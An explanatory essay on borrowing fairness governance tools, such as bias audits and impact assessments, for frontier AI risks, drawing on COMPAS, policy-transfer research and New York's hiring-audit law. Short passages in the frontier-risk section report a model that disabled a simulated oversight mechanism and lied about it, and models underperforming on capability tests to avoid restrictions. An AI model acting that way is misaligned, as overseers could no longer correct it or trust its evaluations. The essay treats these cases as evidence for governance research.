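# When governance templates transfer across AI risks and when they fail

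## Fairness rules, frontier risks and the question of borrowing

Algorithmic fairness is the study and regulation of unjustified differences in how automated systems treat groups of people. These systems rank job applicants, score borrowers or estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. Governments and companies now rely on a few instruments to deal with them: bias audits, impact assessments, published documentation, rules tied to particular uses, and complaints. Each is a governance template, a set of rules and procedures that a legislature or company can take from one problem and apply to another.

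Frontier AI is the newer problem. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time, and its main risks include deception, misuse and loss of control. Lawmakers seldom write rules for a new technology from scratch. They engage in policy transfer, using knowledge about policies or institutions in one setting to develop them in another, and fairness rules are among the AI rules most readily available to borrow. Which of them can transfer to frontier AI, and with what changes, depends a good deal on what they assume about the harm they address.

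### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a tool that Northpointe sold to US courts and jails. A defendant answers a questionnaire, and the software turns the answers into scores from 1 to 10, including one for the risk of reoffending. Judges use the scores to help make decisions such as whom to release before trial.

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published an investigation that made COMPAS the standard example of algorithmic bias. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes the method. Reporters used a public records request to get the scores of 18,610 people in Broward County, Florida, from 2013 and 2014. They kept the pretrial cases, matched them to court and jail records by name and date of birth, and counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending. That left 7,214 people with a full two years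 of follow-up. They classed scores of 5 and above as "higher risk".

The tool's errors differed by race. Among defendants who did not reoffend, 805 of 1,795 black defendants (45%) had a higher-risk score, compared with 349 of 1,488 white defendants (23%). Among those who did reoffend, 48% of white defendants had a low score, compared with 28% of black defendants.

Northpointe answered that its scores meant the same thing for everyone. Black and white defendants with higher-risk scores reoffended at similar rates, 63% and 59%. The company called the gap in error rates "a natural consequence of using unbiased scoring rules" for groups whose scores are spread differently. ProPublica replied that this was the judge's view. A judge wants to know how many people with a given label will reoffend, while a defendant who will never reoffend cares about the chance of getting the label anyway.

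ProPublica and Northpointe both had their arithmetic right, but they used different definitions of fairness. Northpointe relied on predictive parity, under which a high-risk label is right equally often in each group. ProPublica relied on error rate balance, under which people who will not reoffend are equally likely to be labelled high-risk whichever group they belong to, and people who will reoffend are equally likely to be labelled low-risk. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, proved that no tool can generally satisfy both definitions when the groups reoffend at different rates.

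The conflict appears in an example with two groups of 100 people, where 50 members of group A and 20 members of group B will reoffend. A tool flags 60% of the future reoffenders in each group, and 60% of the people it flags in each group do reoffend.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Will reoffend | 50 | 20 |
| Flagged, and will reoffend | 30 | 12 |
| Flagged, but will not reoffend | 20 | 8 |
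| Share of flags that are right | 30 of 50 (60%) | 12 of 20 (60%) |
| Share of non-reoffenders wrongly flagged | 20 of 50 (40%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |

The flags are equally reliable, yet people who would not reoffend are four times as likely to be flagged in group A as in group B. If the designer instead equalises the error rates, the tool still flags 60% of reoffenders in each group and wrongly flags 20% of everyone else. In group A it flags 30 people correctly and 10 wrongly, so 75% of its flags are right. In group B it flags 12 correctly and 16 wrongly, so only 43% are right. A judge who treats flags in both groups alike will be wrong about most of the people flagged in group B.

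Chouldechova's equation gives the general reason:

$$FPR = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-PPV}{PPV}\cdot(1-FNR)$$

Here $p$ is the base rate (the share of the group that reoffends), $PPV$ is the share of flags that are correct, $FNR$ is the share of reoffenders the tool misses and $FPR$ is the share of non-reoffenders it wrongly flags. If two groups have the same $PPV$ and $FNR$ but a different $p$, their $FPR$ must differ, except in trivial cases such as a tool that never raises a false alarm. In the Broward data the base rates were 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants. If $PPV$ and $FNR$ were equal across the two groups, that difference alone would make the $FPR$ for black defendants about 1.6 times that for white defendants. The actual ratio was about 1.9.

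How much this matters depends on what a court does with the label. Chouldechova shows that if a high-risk label brings a longer sentence, the expected gap in sentence length between two groups equals the extra time multiplied by the difference in their chances of getting the label. On ProPublica's figures, if the label added ten months, black defendants who never reoffend would be sentenced to about two months more, on average, than their white counterparts. The base rates are also open to dispute, because they count arrests, which reflect policing as well as crime. A legislature that orders a fairness test therefore has to choose a measure on grounds other than statistics.

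### The usual instruments

A bias audit compares a tool's results across groups defined by characteristics such as sex and race. In US hiring, audits often use the four-fifths rule, which flags any group whose selection rate is under 80% of the highest group's. In an impact assessment, an organisation must write down whom a system might harm and what it will do about that. Published documentation, such as a model card, describes what a model is for, how it performs and where it fails. Rules tied to uses attach duties to a purpose, such as hiring or lending, whatever software is used. Complaints procedures let a person contest a decision or report a harm to someone with the power to act.

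### Three frontier risks

Deception means an AI system causing false beliefs in its users, developers or evaluators as a means to some end, whether or not the system has a mind. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) uses a functional test, under which an algorithm deceives when its operation leads someone to accept a false proposition while the algorithm does not itself operate as though the proposition were true. A strategic omission or a technically true but misleading output can meet that test. *AI Deception* (2025), a survey of the field, uses a narrower definition in which the false belief must also benefit the system, and treats the risk as empirically demonstrated. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a laboratory case in which researchers told a model to reach a goal "at all costs", and the model disabled a simulated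 oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what it had done.

Misuse means deliberately using an AI system to cause harm. It includes scams and fake intimate images, which are common, as well as cyberattacks and help with biological weapons. In 2025, several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make such weapons.

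Loss of control means an AI system acting outside human direction in a way that people cannot readily stop or reverse. Bengio and colleagues say it requires a system with the capabilities to undermine control, a propensity to use them, and a deployment that gives it the opportunity. They concentrate on active cases, in which the system evades oversight. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also counts passive cases, in which people gradually cede control. Experts disagree sharply about the likelihood. Some regard human extinction as a plausible outcome, while others expect that AI systems will never acquire the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch them. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues saw no immediate risk, since agents still failed at long tasks. The Singapore document, from August, cites early signs that highly autonomous, goal-directed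 systems are an imminent concern.

### What a fairness framework takes for granted

Fairness instruments rely on six features that discrimination usually has. No statute lists them, and discrimination itself does not always fit.

1. Harm shows up as a measurable difference in outcomes. ProPublica could find one because the county had scored thousands of people and kept records of what happened to them. An attempt to make a pathogen has no comparison group of this kind, and the gravest events would be so rare that a regulator who waited for a rate would have nothing to calculate. Testers can measure what a model is able to do, but a capability is not a count of injured people.

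2. Harm arises from a particular use by a particular deployer. Broward County used COMPAS for pretrial release, so a rule could address the county or the decision. A frontier model has no single purpose. The same model may draft letters for a school and malicious code for a thief, and the thief will not be filing an impact assessment. Loss of control fits this assumption better than misuse does, since much depends on whether a deployer has given the system access to critical infrastructure and permission to act there.

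3. The system behaves the same in a test and in use. COMPAS gives the same score for the same answers whether an auditor or a jail clerk runs it. A frontier model may show evaluation awareness, the recognition that it may be undergoing a test. Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish test settings from real use more often than before. In some experiments, models got lower scores on capability tests when researchers told them that high scores would trigger restrictions. An honest auditor with full access could then certify behaviour that appears only during audits.

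4. Results can be published safely. Nobody could use ProPublica's error tables to discriminate against anyone. A detailed report of how a model helps with one step of making a weapon, or of the prompt that defeats its safeguards, is useful to exactly the person the safeguards exist to stop. Deception tests have a milder version of the problem, because developers may train later models on published questions and so spoil the test.

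5. Affected people can notice harm and complain. This was already shaky for discrimination: a defendant might learn his own score, but the pattern came to light only when reporters compared thousands of files. For deception the assumption fails almost by definition, since a person who knows enough to complain is no longer deceived. Victims of fraud or fake images do notice, though often without knowing which model, if any, was involved.

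6. Harm can be corrected afterwards. A court can reopen a bail decision or pay compensation, even if it cannot give back the months in jail. Loss of control, in its severe form, leaves no clear path to regaining control, and so any rule that waits for the harm is too late.

These assumptions hold for some AI risks better than others. Ordinary AI-assisted fraud meets most of them, because it has many victims who notice their losses and can sometimes recover the money, while AI help with a biological weapon meets almost none. How well a template transfers depends at least as much on the specific risk as on the template, and "frontier risk" is too broad a category to determine whether a template will work.

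### The dispute between AI ethics and AI safety

Fairness researchers and frontier-risk researchers mostly belong to separate communities, AI ethics and AI safety, and they disagree about whether the two problems should share any governance instruments.

One argument for cooperation between people focused on current AI harms and people focused on frontier risks draws on constitutional law. In an incompletely theorized agreement, parties settle on a concrete policy without sharing the reasons for it. For example, someone worried about scams against vulnerable people and someone worried about the eventual open release of very advanced systems could back the same norms for publishing risky research. Proponents concede that existing rules do not always transfer directly to new problems, but argue that they are often a workable second-best tool and available sooner than a purpose-built one. They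 also concede that such agreements can break down when the technology changes, or be reduced to principles too vague to bind anyone.

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) is a study that looked for common ground in 3,555 papers, 1,775 from the two main AI ethics conferences and 1,780 from safety research. A language model scored each paper from 1 to 4 on how far it engaged with the other field and how far it joined the two fields' concerns, and the researchers checked 272 papers by hand. They classed 95.4% of the 3,555 papers as disengaged. Of the remaining 163, 72 set the two agendas side by side without connecting them, 59 did "critical bridging" (stating disagreements openly while working together on chosen problems) and 32 attacked the other field's framing.

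"Disengaged" is a harsh word for part of that 95.4%, since the category includes any paper that scored low on both scales, even narrow technical work with no reason to mention the other field. The human check is also weaker than it looks, because the researchers reached respectable agreement with the model only after reading its reasons and revising some of their own scores. Still, the 163 papers are useful for borrowing. About three quarters of them, in both fields, deal with what evidence a safety claim needs. Public oversight, including audits and incident reports, comes up in 13 of the 38 bridging papers from safety but only 1 of the 21 from ethics, which is odd given how much of the work on auditing began in ethics. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh want the two fields to share problems but think separate communities may be worth keeping.

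Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, used keywords and then a language model to select 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from 102,329 published at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They then mapped coauthorship among the 4,564 authors who had at least two papers each. They found that 83.1% of collaborations were within one field. The top 1% of authors lay on 58% of the shortest paths between the fields, which the paper presents as a sign of fragility, although the share was still 52.9% when the labels were shuffled at random. Half of these authors had also published in both vocabularies, so the gap is probably less stark than the 83.1% figure implies.

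Roytburg and Miller propose shared benchmarks, such as one that requires a model to resist jailbreaks (prompts that bypass its safeguards) while meeting group fairness constraints. The COMPAS dispute would immediately resurface, because someone would have to choose which fairness constraint to use. Both studies examine research papers, and neither tested whether a governance instrument works for both kinds of risk.

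Others prefer separate institutions, and the British government has acted on that view. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then Technology Secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute, the state body that tests advanced models, the AI Security Institute. According to the UK Parliament's *Letter AI Security Institute* (2025), the institute would concentrate on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and fraud, and would "not focus on issues such as bias or freedom of speech". In his statement to Parliament (copy at Parallel Parliament, 2025), Kyle also said that the team had always had these priorities and that its work did not centre on "deciding what counts as bias and discrimination". His department would handle those questions elsewhere, partly through the fairness innovation challenge programme.

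Taken at face value, this is a division of labour, and there is a case for it. Weapons and cyber testing need specialist staff, and a security body is better placed to hold results that nobody should publish. But in The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, said the narrower remit risked leaving a range of harms unaddressed, including some the government had previously promised to tackle through its own institute. He said it was unclear whether there was still a plan for them.

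The *International AI Safety Report* has narrowed in the same direction. Its 2025 edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, but the 2026 edition leaves them to other assessments, including one by a United Nations panel. Roytburg and Miller had already complained that the 2025 edition largely neglected bias.

A third group objects to the attention given to improbable catastrophes. They make what Roytburg and Miller call the distraction argument, that this focus takes limited talent, funding and public concern away from harms that already fall mostly on marginalised people, and delays justice for them until speculative risks have been dealt with. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found outright rejection of the other field's framing in 1.48% of ethics papers and 0.34% of safety papers. Some of the ethics papers argue that fears about loss of control assume abilities that deployed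 systems often lack.

That last point was stronger a few years ago, before there was laboratory evidence of deception and oversight evasion. The claim about diversion doesn't depend on it, because a risk can be real and still draw money away from people whom automated systems are harming today. Finding out whether it does would take data on budgets and staff, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh did not study funding. Safety researchers, for their part, complain that calls for justice or inclusion are often too vague to build into a system. The fairness instruments that ethics researchers helped develop partly answer this complaint, since a bias audit is among the most concrete regulatory requirements.

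## What research on policy transfer says about success and failure

Political scientists have studied this kind of borrowing for decades, mostly by following a policy from one government to another. American researchers began by mapping how laws spread between neighbouring states, and paid less attention to how a law changed as it spread. A largely European literature, prominent since the early 1990s, looks more closely at the people who borrow policies and what they choose. Benson and Jordan (2011) note that some of these researchers promote transfer as a way to fix problems that home-grown policies have failed to solve. A smaller body of work tries to explain why a policy that works well in one place works badly in another.

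### Dolowitz and Marsh's framework

Much of the research on policy transfer starts from a framework in Dolowitz and Marsh's *Learning from abroad* (2000). They ask why governments borrow policies, who does the borrowing, what they take and from where, how closely they follow the original, what helps or hinders them, and how all this affects whether the policy succeeds.

Policy borrowing ranges from voluntary to coerced. At the voluntary end, officials who are unhappy with a policy at home look elsewhere and adopt a better one. At the other end, an outside power imposes its rules, as colonial governments did. Most cases fall in between. A government may have signed a treaty that obliges it to act, need a loan and accept the lender's conditions, or fear looking backward if it does nothing.

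The degree of borrowing varies too. Suppose a city admires another city's hygiene grades for restaurants. If it adopts the same points scale and the same card in the window, it is copying. If it takes only the idea that diners should see inspection results and writes its own scale, that is emulation. It could also combine one city's window card with another's surprise inspections. Or the grades might only inspire it to do something about food poisoning, and it retrains its inspectors without using any part of the original system.

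Dolowitz and Marsh name three causes of failure. Uninformed transfer means borrowing a policy without knowing enough about how it works at its source. Incomplete transfer means borrowing it without the elements that made it work there. Inappropriate transfer means borrowing it without allowing for relevant differences between the source and the new setting.

Stone's *Understanding the transfer of policy failure* (2017) applies these categories to the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, which in the late twentieth century required borrowing countries to deregulate, liberalise and privatise. Privatisation depends on secure property rights and a developed legal system. Many of these countries had neither and had no time to build them, and the sales brought widespread corruption. Critics mostly call these transfers incomplete and inappropriate.

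A policy can also be transferred intact and still be a bad one. Stone's example is pay-for-performance, a management method that the US government took from business and made a centrepiece of its 1978 civil service reform. Researchers have assessed it many times and found it largely unsuccessful in the federal government, and companies had trouble with it too. Governments in Europe, the United States and Australia nevertheless kept adopting it, because its advocates offered a ready-made solution when officials wanted to fix staff appraisal.

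Observers can make the opposite mistake and reject a good rule because its source applied it badly. Bardach's *The Extrapolation Problem* describes a county that requires owners to keep a 15-foot gap between flammable shrubs and their houses. Property owners resist, and the county hardly enforces the rule. Officials from another county conclude that regulation doesn't work, although it might have worked with a public education campaign. A borrower therefore needs to know whether disappointing results at the source came from a poor rule or poor enforcement.

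### The Child Support Agency

Dolowitz and Marsh use Britain's Child Support Agency to illustrate all three sources of failure. Around 1990, fewer than a third of lone mothers in Britain received regular maintenance from their children's fathers, and the state supported many of the rest. Ministers looked to the United States, particularly Wisconsin, where courts normally set a father's payment as a fixed share of his income (17% for one child, 25% for two) and employers deducted it from his wages. Parliament passed the Child Support Act in 1991, and the agency opened in April 1993 with a national formula and powers to collect payments.

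The British version lacked two features that had softened the American one. First, American judges could depart from the standard percentage when it would be unfair, but the British formula gave officials almost no discretion. It also applied to parents who had already settled, so a father who had given up his share of the house in return for low maintenance could get a large new bill. Second, American states let a mother on welfare keep the first $50 they collected each month. In Britain, maintenance reduced a mother's main benefit pound for pound, so the poorest mothers gained nothing by cooperating.

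That made the transfer incomplete. It was also uninformed, because ministers concentrated on one state in a varied federal system, and that state's formula had been the normal rule for only a few years. It was inappropriate because the aims differed. Wisconsin's reformers mainly wanted to raise the incomes of children in lone-parent families, while the British government also wanted to cut benefit spending, which many accounts describe as its main aim. The agency missed its savings target in its first year, and its chief executive resigned in 1994. Parliament allowed departures from the formula in 1995, and in 2006 the government decided to replace the agency.

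Borrowing from Wisconsin was only part of the problem. Backlogs, poor computer systems and a target that rewarded pursuing fathers who already paid would have hurt a scheme designed entirely in Britain too. The three categories also overlap here, since the missing judge could count either as a part Britain didn't copy or as a difference between the two legal systems.

### When a programme can move

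Richard Rose, a political scientist at the University of Strathclyde, asks in *What is Lesson-Drawing?* (Rose 2008, first printed in 1991) under what circumstances, and to what extent, a programme that is effective in one place can transfer to another. He argues that officials normally look for new knowledge only when they are dissatisfied. They look first at places that feel close to them, which may not be the places they could learn the most from. Stone makes a similar point about British officials, who tend to look to North America, the European Union and parts of the Commonwealth.

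According to Rose's 1993 book *Lesson-Drawing in Public Policy*, a programme is easier to transfer when it has few unique elements, works through a simple chain of cause and effect, and requires only a small change. It also helps if the borrower has similar resources, institutions that can stand in for the original ones, and values that match the programme's, and if the two governments' programmes already depend on each other. The Child Support Agency did poorly on several of these conditions. It replaced courts with a new national bureaucracy, changed the finances of a great many families at once, and served a different purpose from the programme it was modelled on.

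The chapter *Can a lesson be applied?*, in a later book by Rose, sets out three practical tests. A government needs space for the new programme among its existing commitments, the resources to carry it out, and beliefs and practices that don't conflict with what the lesson requires. The resource test is the easiest to overlook when a government borrows a legal text, because copying the text takes almost no resources.

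### Isomorphism and mimicry

Rose, like Dolowitz and Marsh, mostly has in mind borrowers who want the policy to work. Sociologists offer another explanation for why rules spread. In *The iron cage revisited*, DiMaggio and Powell (1983) identified three causes of isomorphism, the tendency of organisations in the same field to become alike. Coercive isomorphism comes from legal pressure or from pressure by an organisation that the others depend on for money. Mimetic isomorphism occurs when managers who don't know what works copy an organisation that seems successful or respectable. Normative isomorphism comes from shared professional norms, because people with the same training who attend the same conferences tend to see the same solutions as proper. AI companies have similar safety frameworks, so they are an obvious place to look for all three.

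None of these processes requires evidence that the practice makes an organisation better at its job, so the theory implies that a rule can become popular without working.

Matt Andrews, Lant Pritchett and Michael Woolcock, who study why governments in poor countries so often fail to carry out their own policies, developed the idea further with the concept of isomorphic mimicry, in which an organisation takes on the outward form of a working institution without its function. They compare it to animal mimicry, such as a harmless snake that may escape predators because it looks venomous. A government under pressure from donors can pass a model law and open a new agency, and the donors can count both as progress. These steps bring in money whether or not the agency does anything, so nobody has much reason to build its capacity. Stone describes something similar when politicians copy foreign models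 to look modern or credible. She calls this emulation "blind" because it involves no added reflection.

Legal history has many possible examples of failed transfer. After communism, Russia imported the most sophisticated company law in its region, but companies there kept violating shareholders' rights. In early twentieth-century China, many firms called themselves limited liability companies but remained unincorporated family businesses. Both examples appear in a study that tried to measure how much it matters how a country borrows law.

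### Transplanted legal systems

Berkowitz, Pistor and Richard (2001), in *Economic Development, Legality, and the Transplant Effect*, classified 49 non-socialist countries by how they acquired their formal legal systems, which most did during the nineteenth century. Ten, including England, France and Germany, developed theirs largely at home, and the other 39 received theirs from one of the ten. The researchers called a transplant receptive if the country had adapted the foreign law to local conditions or if its people already knew the law's basic principles. By this definition, 11 of the 39 transplants were receptive.

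Japan is an example of adaptation. Over decades, it brought in Western law piecemeal through court decisions, drafted codes along French lines, and finally chose a mostly German model that left room for local custom. Colombia copied Spain's commercial code of 1829 with few changes. One change removed the need for state approval to form a corporation, and the lawmakers apparently did not know how this would affect business. When Colombia revised the code at the end of the century, using a Chilean model, it made approval compulsory, although most other countries had relaxed the rule by then. A country can adapt a law without rewriting much of it, as long as the choice is informed.

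To measure how well each legal system worked, the researchers combined five survey ratings from 1980 to 1995, each on a scale from zero to ten, into an index they called legality:

$$L = 0.381\,J + 0.578\,R + 0.503\,C + 0.347\,E + 0.384\,K$$

Here $J$ is the efficiency of the courts, $R$ is the rule of law, $C$ is the absence of corruption, and $E$ and $K$ are higher when the government is less likely to seize property or repudiate contracts. The weights come from principal components analysis, which finds the combination of correlated measures that captures the most variation among them. The researchers then used regression to estimate how the index differed with the manner of transplantation, legal family (English, French, German or Scandinavian) and membership of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

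Unreceptive transplants scored about 3.0 points lower on the index, or 0.7 of a standard deviation. By the weights above, that equals about 1.4 points on each of the five scales. Receptive transplants did as well as the countries that built their own systems. The choice of legal family mattered less. Countries with French-derived systems scored 0.48 of a standard deviation lower, while English, German and Scandinavian systems were indistinguishable.

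Differences in the written law could not explain the gap. The researchers compared the written shareholder and creditor rights of origin and transplant countries, and 19 of their 22 comparisons showed no significant difference. They argue that law depends on people understanding it. Citizens must find a law meaningful enough to use, and judges and lawyers must know the reasoning behind it to develop it. When people don't use a law, they also don't demand better courts.

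Countries with poor legal systems tended to have lower incomes. In the model, a poor reception of foreign law lowered income only by weakening the legal system, but the effect was large. Colombia had an income of $1,400 a head in 1994, and would have had an estimated income of roughly $3,785 if it had received its law well.

That last figure warrants caution because the study compares countries at roughly one time and can't rule out that something else made some of them both receptive and prosperous. Several receptive transplants, such as Australia and Canada, were colonies whose European settlers brought English law with them, along with much else, and took power and resources from the people already there. Of the 21 countries that were origins or receptive transplants, 18 belonged to the OECD, compared with 4 of the 28 unreceptive transplants. Berkowitz and colleagues controlled for OECD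 membership, moved doubtful countries between categories and tried a different index for 1997 and 1998, on which the gap widened to 0.87 of a standard deviation. The association looks solid, but the causal explanation is less certain.

### Objections to the framework

In *The limitations of 'policy transfer' and 'lesson drawing' for public policy research* (2003), James and Lodge argue that Dolowitz and Marsh's three types of failure relabel aspects of failure as forms of transfer and give no independent reason for the outcome. When a policy fails, a researcher can always find some feature of the original that the borrower left out and call the transfer incomplete. Had the policy succeeded, the same omission would have counted as sensible adaptation.

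Critics also complain that the framework puts conflicting theories under the single heading of "transfer". A theory in which officials search rationally for the best policy makes different predictions from one in which they copy a prestigious neighbour.

A researcher can avoid this circularity by judging the borrowing on evidence other than its result. Berkowitz and colleagues did roughly this. They classified countries by how their law arrived and separately measured how well their courts performed, usually about a century later. The classification required judgment, and knowing which countries grew rich could have influenced it, but the outcome wasn't part of the definition of the categories. For a single case, a researcher can do the equivalent by naming a supporting part, explaining how it made the policy work at the source, and only then looking at what happened without it. The explanation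 holds up fairly well in the child support case, because a mother has much more reason to help find the father if she may keep $50 a month than if she may keep nothing.

Stone would drop the idea of failed transfer altogether. She prefers the term "translation" because policies rarely arrive whole. Officials, consultants, think tanks and professional bodies reinterpret them on the way, and the receiving country mixes them with what it already has. Chinese officials, for example, have taken pieces from several foreign and domestic models and fitted them to existing institutions. On this view, a borrowed policy may succeed even if it looks nothing like the original, and success normally comes through trial and error.

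Many governments now publish registers of AI systems, but the registers differ in what they record. *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (Das and Guha, 2026) compared 8,368 records covering 72 countries. It grouped the registers' columns into 23 common fields and checked which fields each register had. All of them listed a system's name and the organisation responsible. Only the US register had a field for how to appeal, and only the Dutch and US registers had a field for risks. Registers with more fields didn't always have more complete records. The US register had 21 of the 23 fields, but on average only 54.9% of them were filled in, while Argentina's had five, all filled in.

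Das and Guha also tested whether governments that created registers at about the same time had made similar ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, pairs of registers adopted within two years of each other had an average similarity of 0.54, and other pairs 0.50, a difference that could easily be chance. They warn that similar forms don't prove that one government copied another, because both may have faced the same administrative problem, and that a widely shared name doesn't mean the instruments do the same job. For example, a register with no field for explaining how to contest a decision does little to help a citizen who wants to contest one.

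Stone is right that borrowers change what they borrow, so anyone who judges success by how faithful the copy is will misjudge many cases. But that doesn't make failure a matter of interpretation. Stone herself starts from a definition in which a policy fails if it misses its proponents' goals and has little support, and a government that adapts a policy creatively can still miss its goals. This matters more when the policy is meant to prevent severe harm, because the people affected may not survive the trial and error.

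Stone also contributed the idea of negative lessons, or learning what not to do. For example, Canadian policymakers watched thirty years of heavy American regulation of endangered species and chose a law that favoured voluntary stewardship. Researchers have paid these lessons little attention, partly because decisions not to copy a policy are rarely documented. Campaigners also use negative lessons to defeat opponents' proposals, so these lessons need as much checking as positive ones.

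### From countries to risks

Nearly all of this research compares countries. We would be extending it if we used it to predict whether a policy instrument designed to address discrimination will work on deception or loss of control. Nobody has tested that extension on a scale close to that of the legal transplant study.

There is some support for applying findings about transfer between countries to transfer between policy areas. Dolowitz and Marsh define transfer as movement between political settings, past or present, and Stone includes movement between policy sectors within one country. Pay-for-performance had problems in business that recurred when government adopted it. Isomorphism is a theory about organisations, so it can also apply within a single country. The basic mechanism seems general too, since a rule that relied on some supporting part will probably work less well without it,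 whether the rule has moved to another country or another ministry.

Transferring a rule between AI risks changes the problem it has to address, which makes research on transfer between countries harder to apply. When Britain borrowed from Wisconsin's child support system, the institutions differed, but both places had much the same problem of parents who had an income and weren't paying. When a legislature applies a hiring audit rule to a frontier model, the problem changes, even though the courts, lawyers and officials may all stay the same. Studies of transplanted law offer little guidance on whether a test can measure the new harm, or on what happens if the system detects that it is being tested.

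Berkowitz and colleagues argue that law works better among people who already understand it, which favours reusing a familiar instrument within the same country. Lawyers and company staff know what an audit is, so a new rule requiring one will cause less confusion than an unfamiliar licence would. But the same familiarity may stop them asking whether the audit detects anything. An official reading a well-formatted report has no obvious reason to suspect that the method doesn't suit the risk.

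### Four questions for the cases

Each case of borrowing for AI therefore raises four questions. The framework supplies three of them, and the work on isomorphism supplies the fourth.

Adoption by many governments doesn't prove that a template worked at its source, as pay-for-performance shows. The evidence has to show that the template reduced the harm, or at least changed what companies did. If the results were disappointing, the next question is whether enforcement was the problem. Legislatures can fix many other problems with a borrowed rule after they pass it, but if the original never worked, it may not be worth borrowing.

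The success of a transferred policy may depend on whether the borrowers carried over its supporting parts, such as a judge with discretion, an agency with staff, or a reason for the people affected to cooperate. These parts are often outside the text that legislators copy. To avoid the circularity that James and Lodge identified, researchers have to explain what a part did at the source before they blame a failure on its absence.

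Whether a template transfers well depends partly on how well it fits the new risk. Judging that fit relies most on extending the research from countries to risks. The six assumptions behind fairness rules matter here, including that harm shows up in outcomes and that systems behave the same in tests as in use. If the fit is poor, the instrument may need redesigning, in which case Stone's translation is a better model than copying.

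Knowing who pushed to borrow a rule suggests where to look for mimicry, because people who need to be seen to act can get what they want from the rule's form alone. A legislature may have looked for the best available rule, a regulator may have chosen one its staff already knew, or companies may have favoured a form they could satisfy cheaply. But these motives don't settle whether the rule works, since a company can have selfish reasons for backing a good one.

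## New York City's bias audits of hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144, which requires a yearly bias audit of some hiring software, is the best-known attempt to govern algorithmic bias by audit. When enforcement began in July 2023, no other jurisdiction required bias audits of commercial software. Lawmakers who want independent audits of something else, including frontier AI developers, can point to it as a model already in use. Copying it because it is famous would be an uninformed transfer, because the evidence from its first years is mostly unfavorable. The law also requires much less than some news outlets reported in 2023, when they said companies would have to prove their hiring software was free of racist or sexist bias.

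### What employers have to do

The New York City Council passed *Local Law 144 of 2021* that November, and it took effect without the mayor's signature. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the city's consumer and workplace laws, finished the detailed rules in April 2023.

The law applies to employers and employment agencies that use an "automated employment decision tool" to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion. It covers jobs done at a New York City office at least part of the time, remote jobs attached to an office there, and any agency located in the city. Companies that sell the software have no duties under it, but they may arrange an audit for their customers.

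Hiring software counts as such a tool only if it uses machine learning, statistics or a similar technique to produce a simple output, such as a score or a ranking, that is used to "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. Under DCWP's narrow definition of that phrase, the employer must rely on the output alone, give it more weight than any other criterion, or use it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way. A firm that gives a software score and an interview equal weight doesn't need an audit, so two firms can use the same product on similar applicants and have different duties.

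An independent auditor must have tested the tool within the past year. The auditor can't have helped develop, sell or use the tool, and can't work for or have a financial interest in the employer or the vendor. Anyone else may do the audit, since the city does not approve or license auditors.

Before using the tool, the employer must post a summary of the audit on its website. The summary gives the date, the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group, the results for each group, and the number of people whose sex or race is unknown. The employer must also give applicants who live in the city at least ten business days' notice that it will use the tool. The notice must include instructions for requesting a different process, though the employer doesn't have to offer one.

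The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one. Each day of use without a valid audit counts as a separate violation, as does each missing notice.

An employer can comply with the law even if the audit results it publishes are very poor. The department's FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (DCWP, 2023), confirms that the law does not require employers to act on the results, though other laws against discrimination still apply. DCWP enforces only the audit and notice requirements and refers discrimination claims to the city's Commission on Human Rights.

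### The impact ratio and the four-fifths rule

For each group, the auditor calculates a selection rate, which is the share of the group's applicants whom the tool moves forward. The impact ratio is that rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, give the example of a job with 100 male and 100 female applicants, where the tool advances 50 men and 40 women:

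$$\text{impact ratio for women} = \frac{40/100}{50/100} = 0.8$$

The men's ratio is 1 because they are the most selected group. Auditors must run the same calculation for race and ethnicity, and for combinations such as Black women or Asian men.

Under the four-fifths rule, US federal enforcement agencies generally treated a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a hiring practice disadvantages a group, intentionally or not. The women's ratio in the example is exactly 0.8. If the tool had advanced 39 of them, the ratio would have been 0.78, which is below the threshold. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law on workplace discrimination, has called the rule "merely a rule of thumb". A low ratio can lead to an investigation or help someone who sues, but it doesn't prove discrimination, and a high one doesn't rule it out. Local Law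 144 uses the federal formula without the threshold, so no ratio, however low, violates it.

The ratio is unstable for small groups. In an example in the city's rule, a tool advances 7 of 17 Native American women, which gives them a ratio of 0.79. One more success would raise it to 0.90. The rule lets auditors leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, as long as they justify the omission and still report the group's numbers. This avoids false alarms, but the applicants left out of the ratios are mostly Indigenous.

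Some tools score applicants without selecting anyone. For these, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the overall median. Gerchick and colleagues object that employers set their own cut-offs, which are often far from the median. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, so the published ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 1. If the employer interviews only the top 20 scorers and 15 of them are men, a woman's chance of an interview is a third of a man's.

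### Missing audits

In autumn 2023, 155 Cornell University students looked for the required documents as a job seeker would, for the study *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024). They spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed profiles. Among 391 employers they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers that had New York jobs open at the time, 14 had posted an audit.

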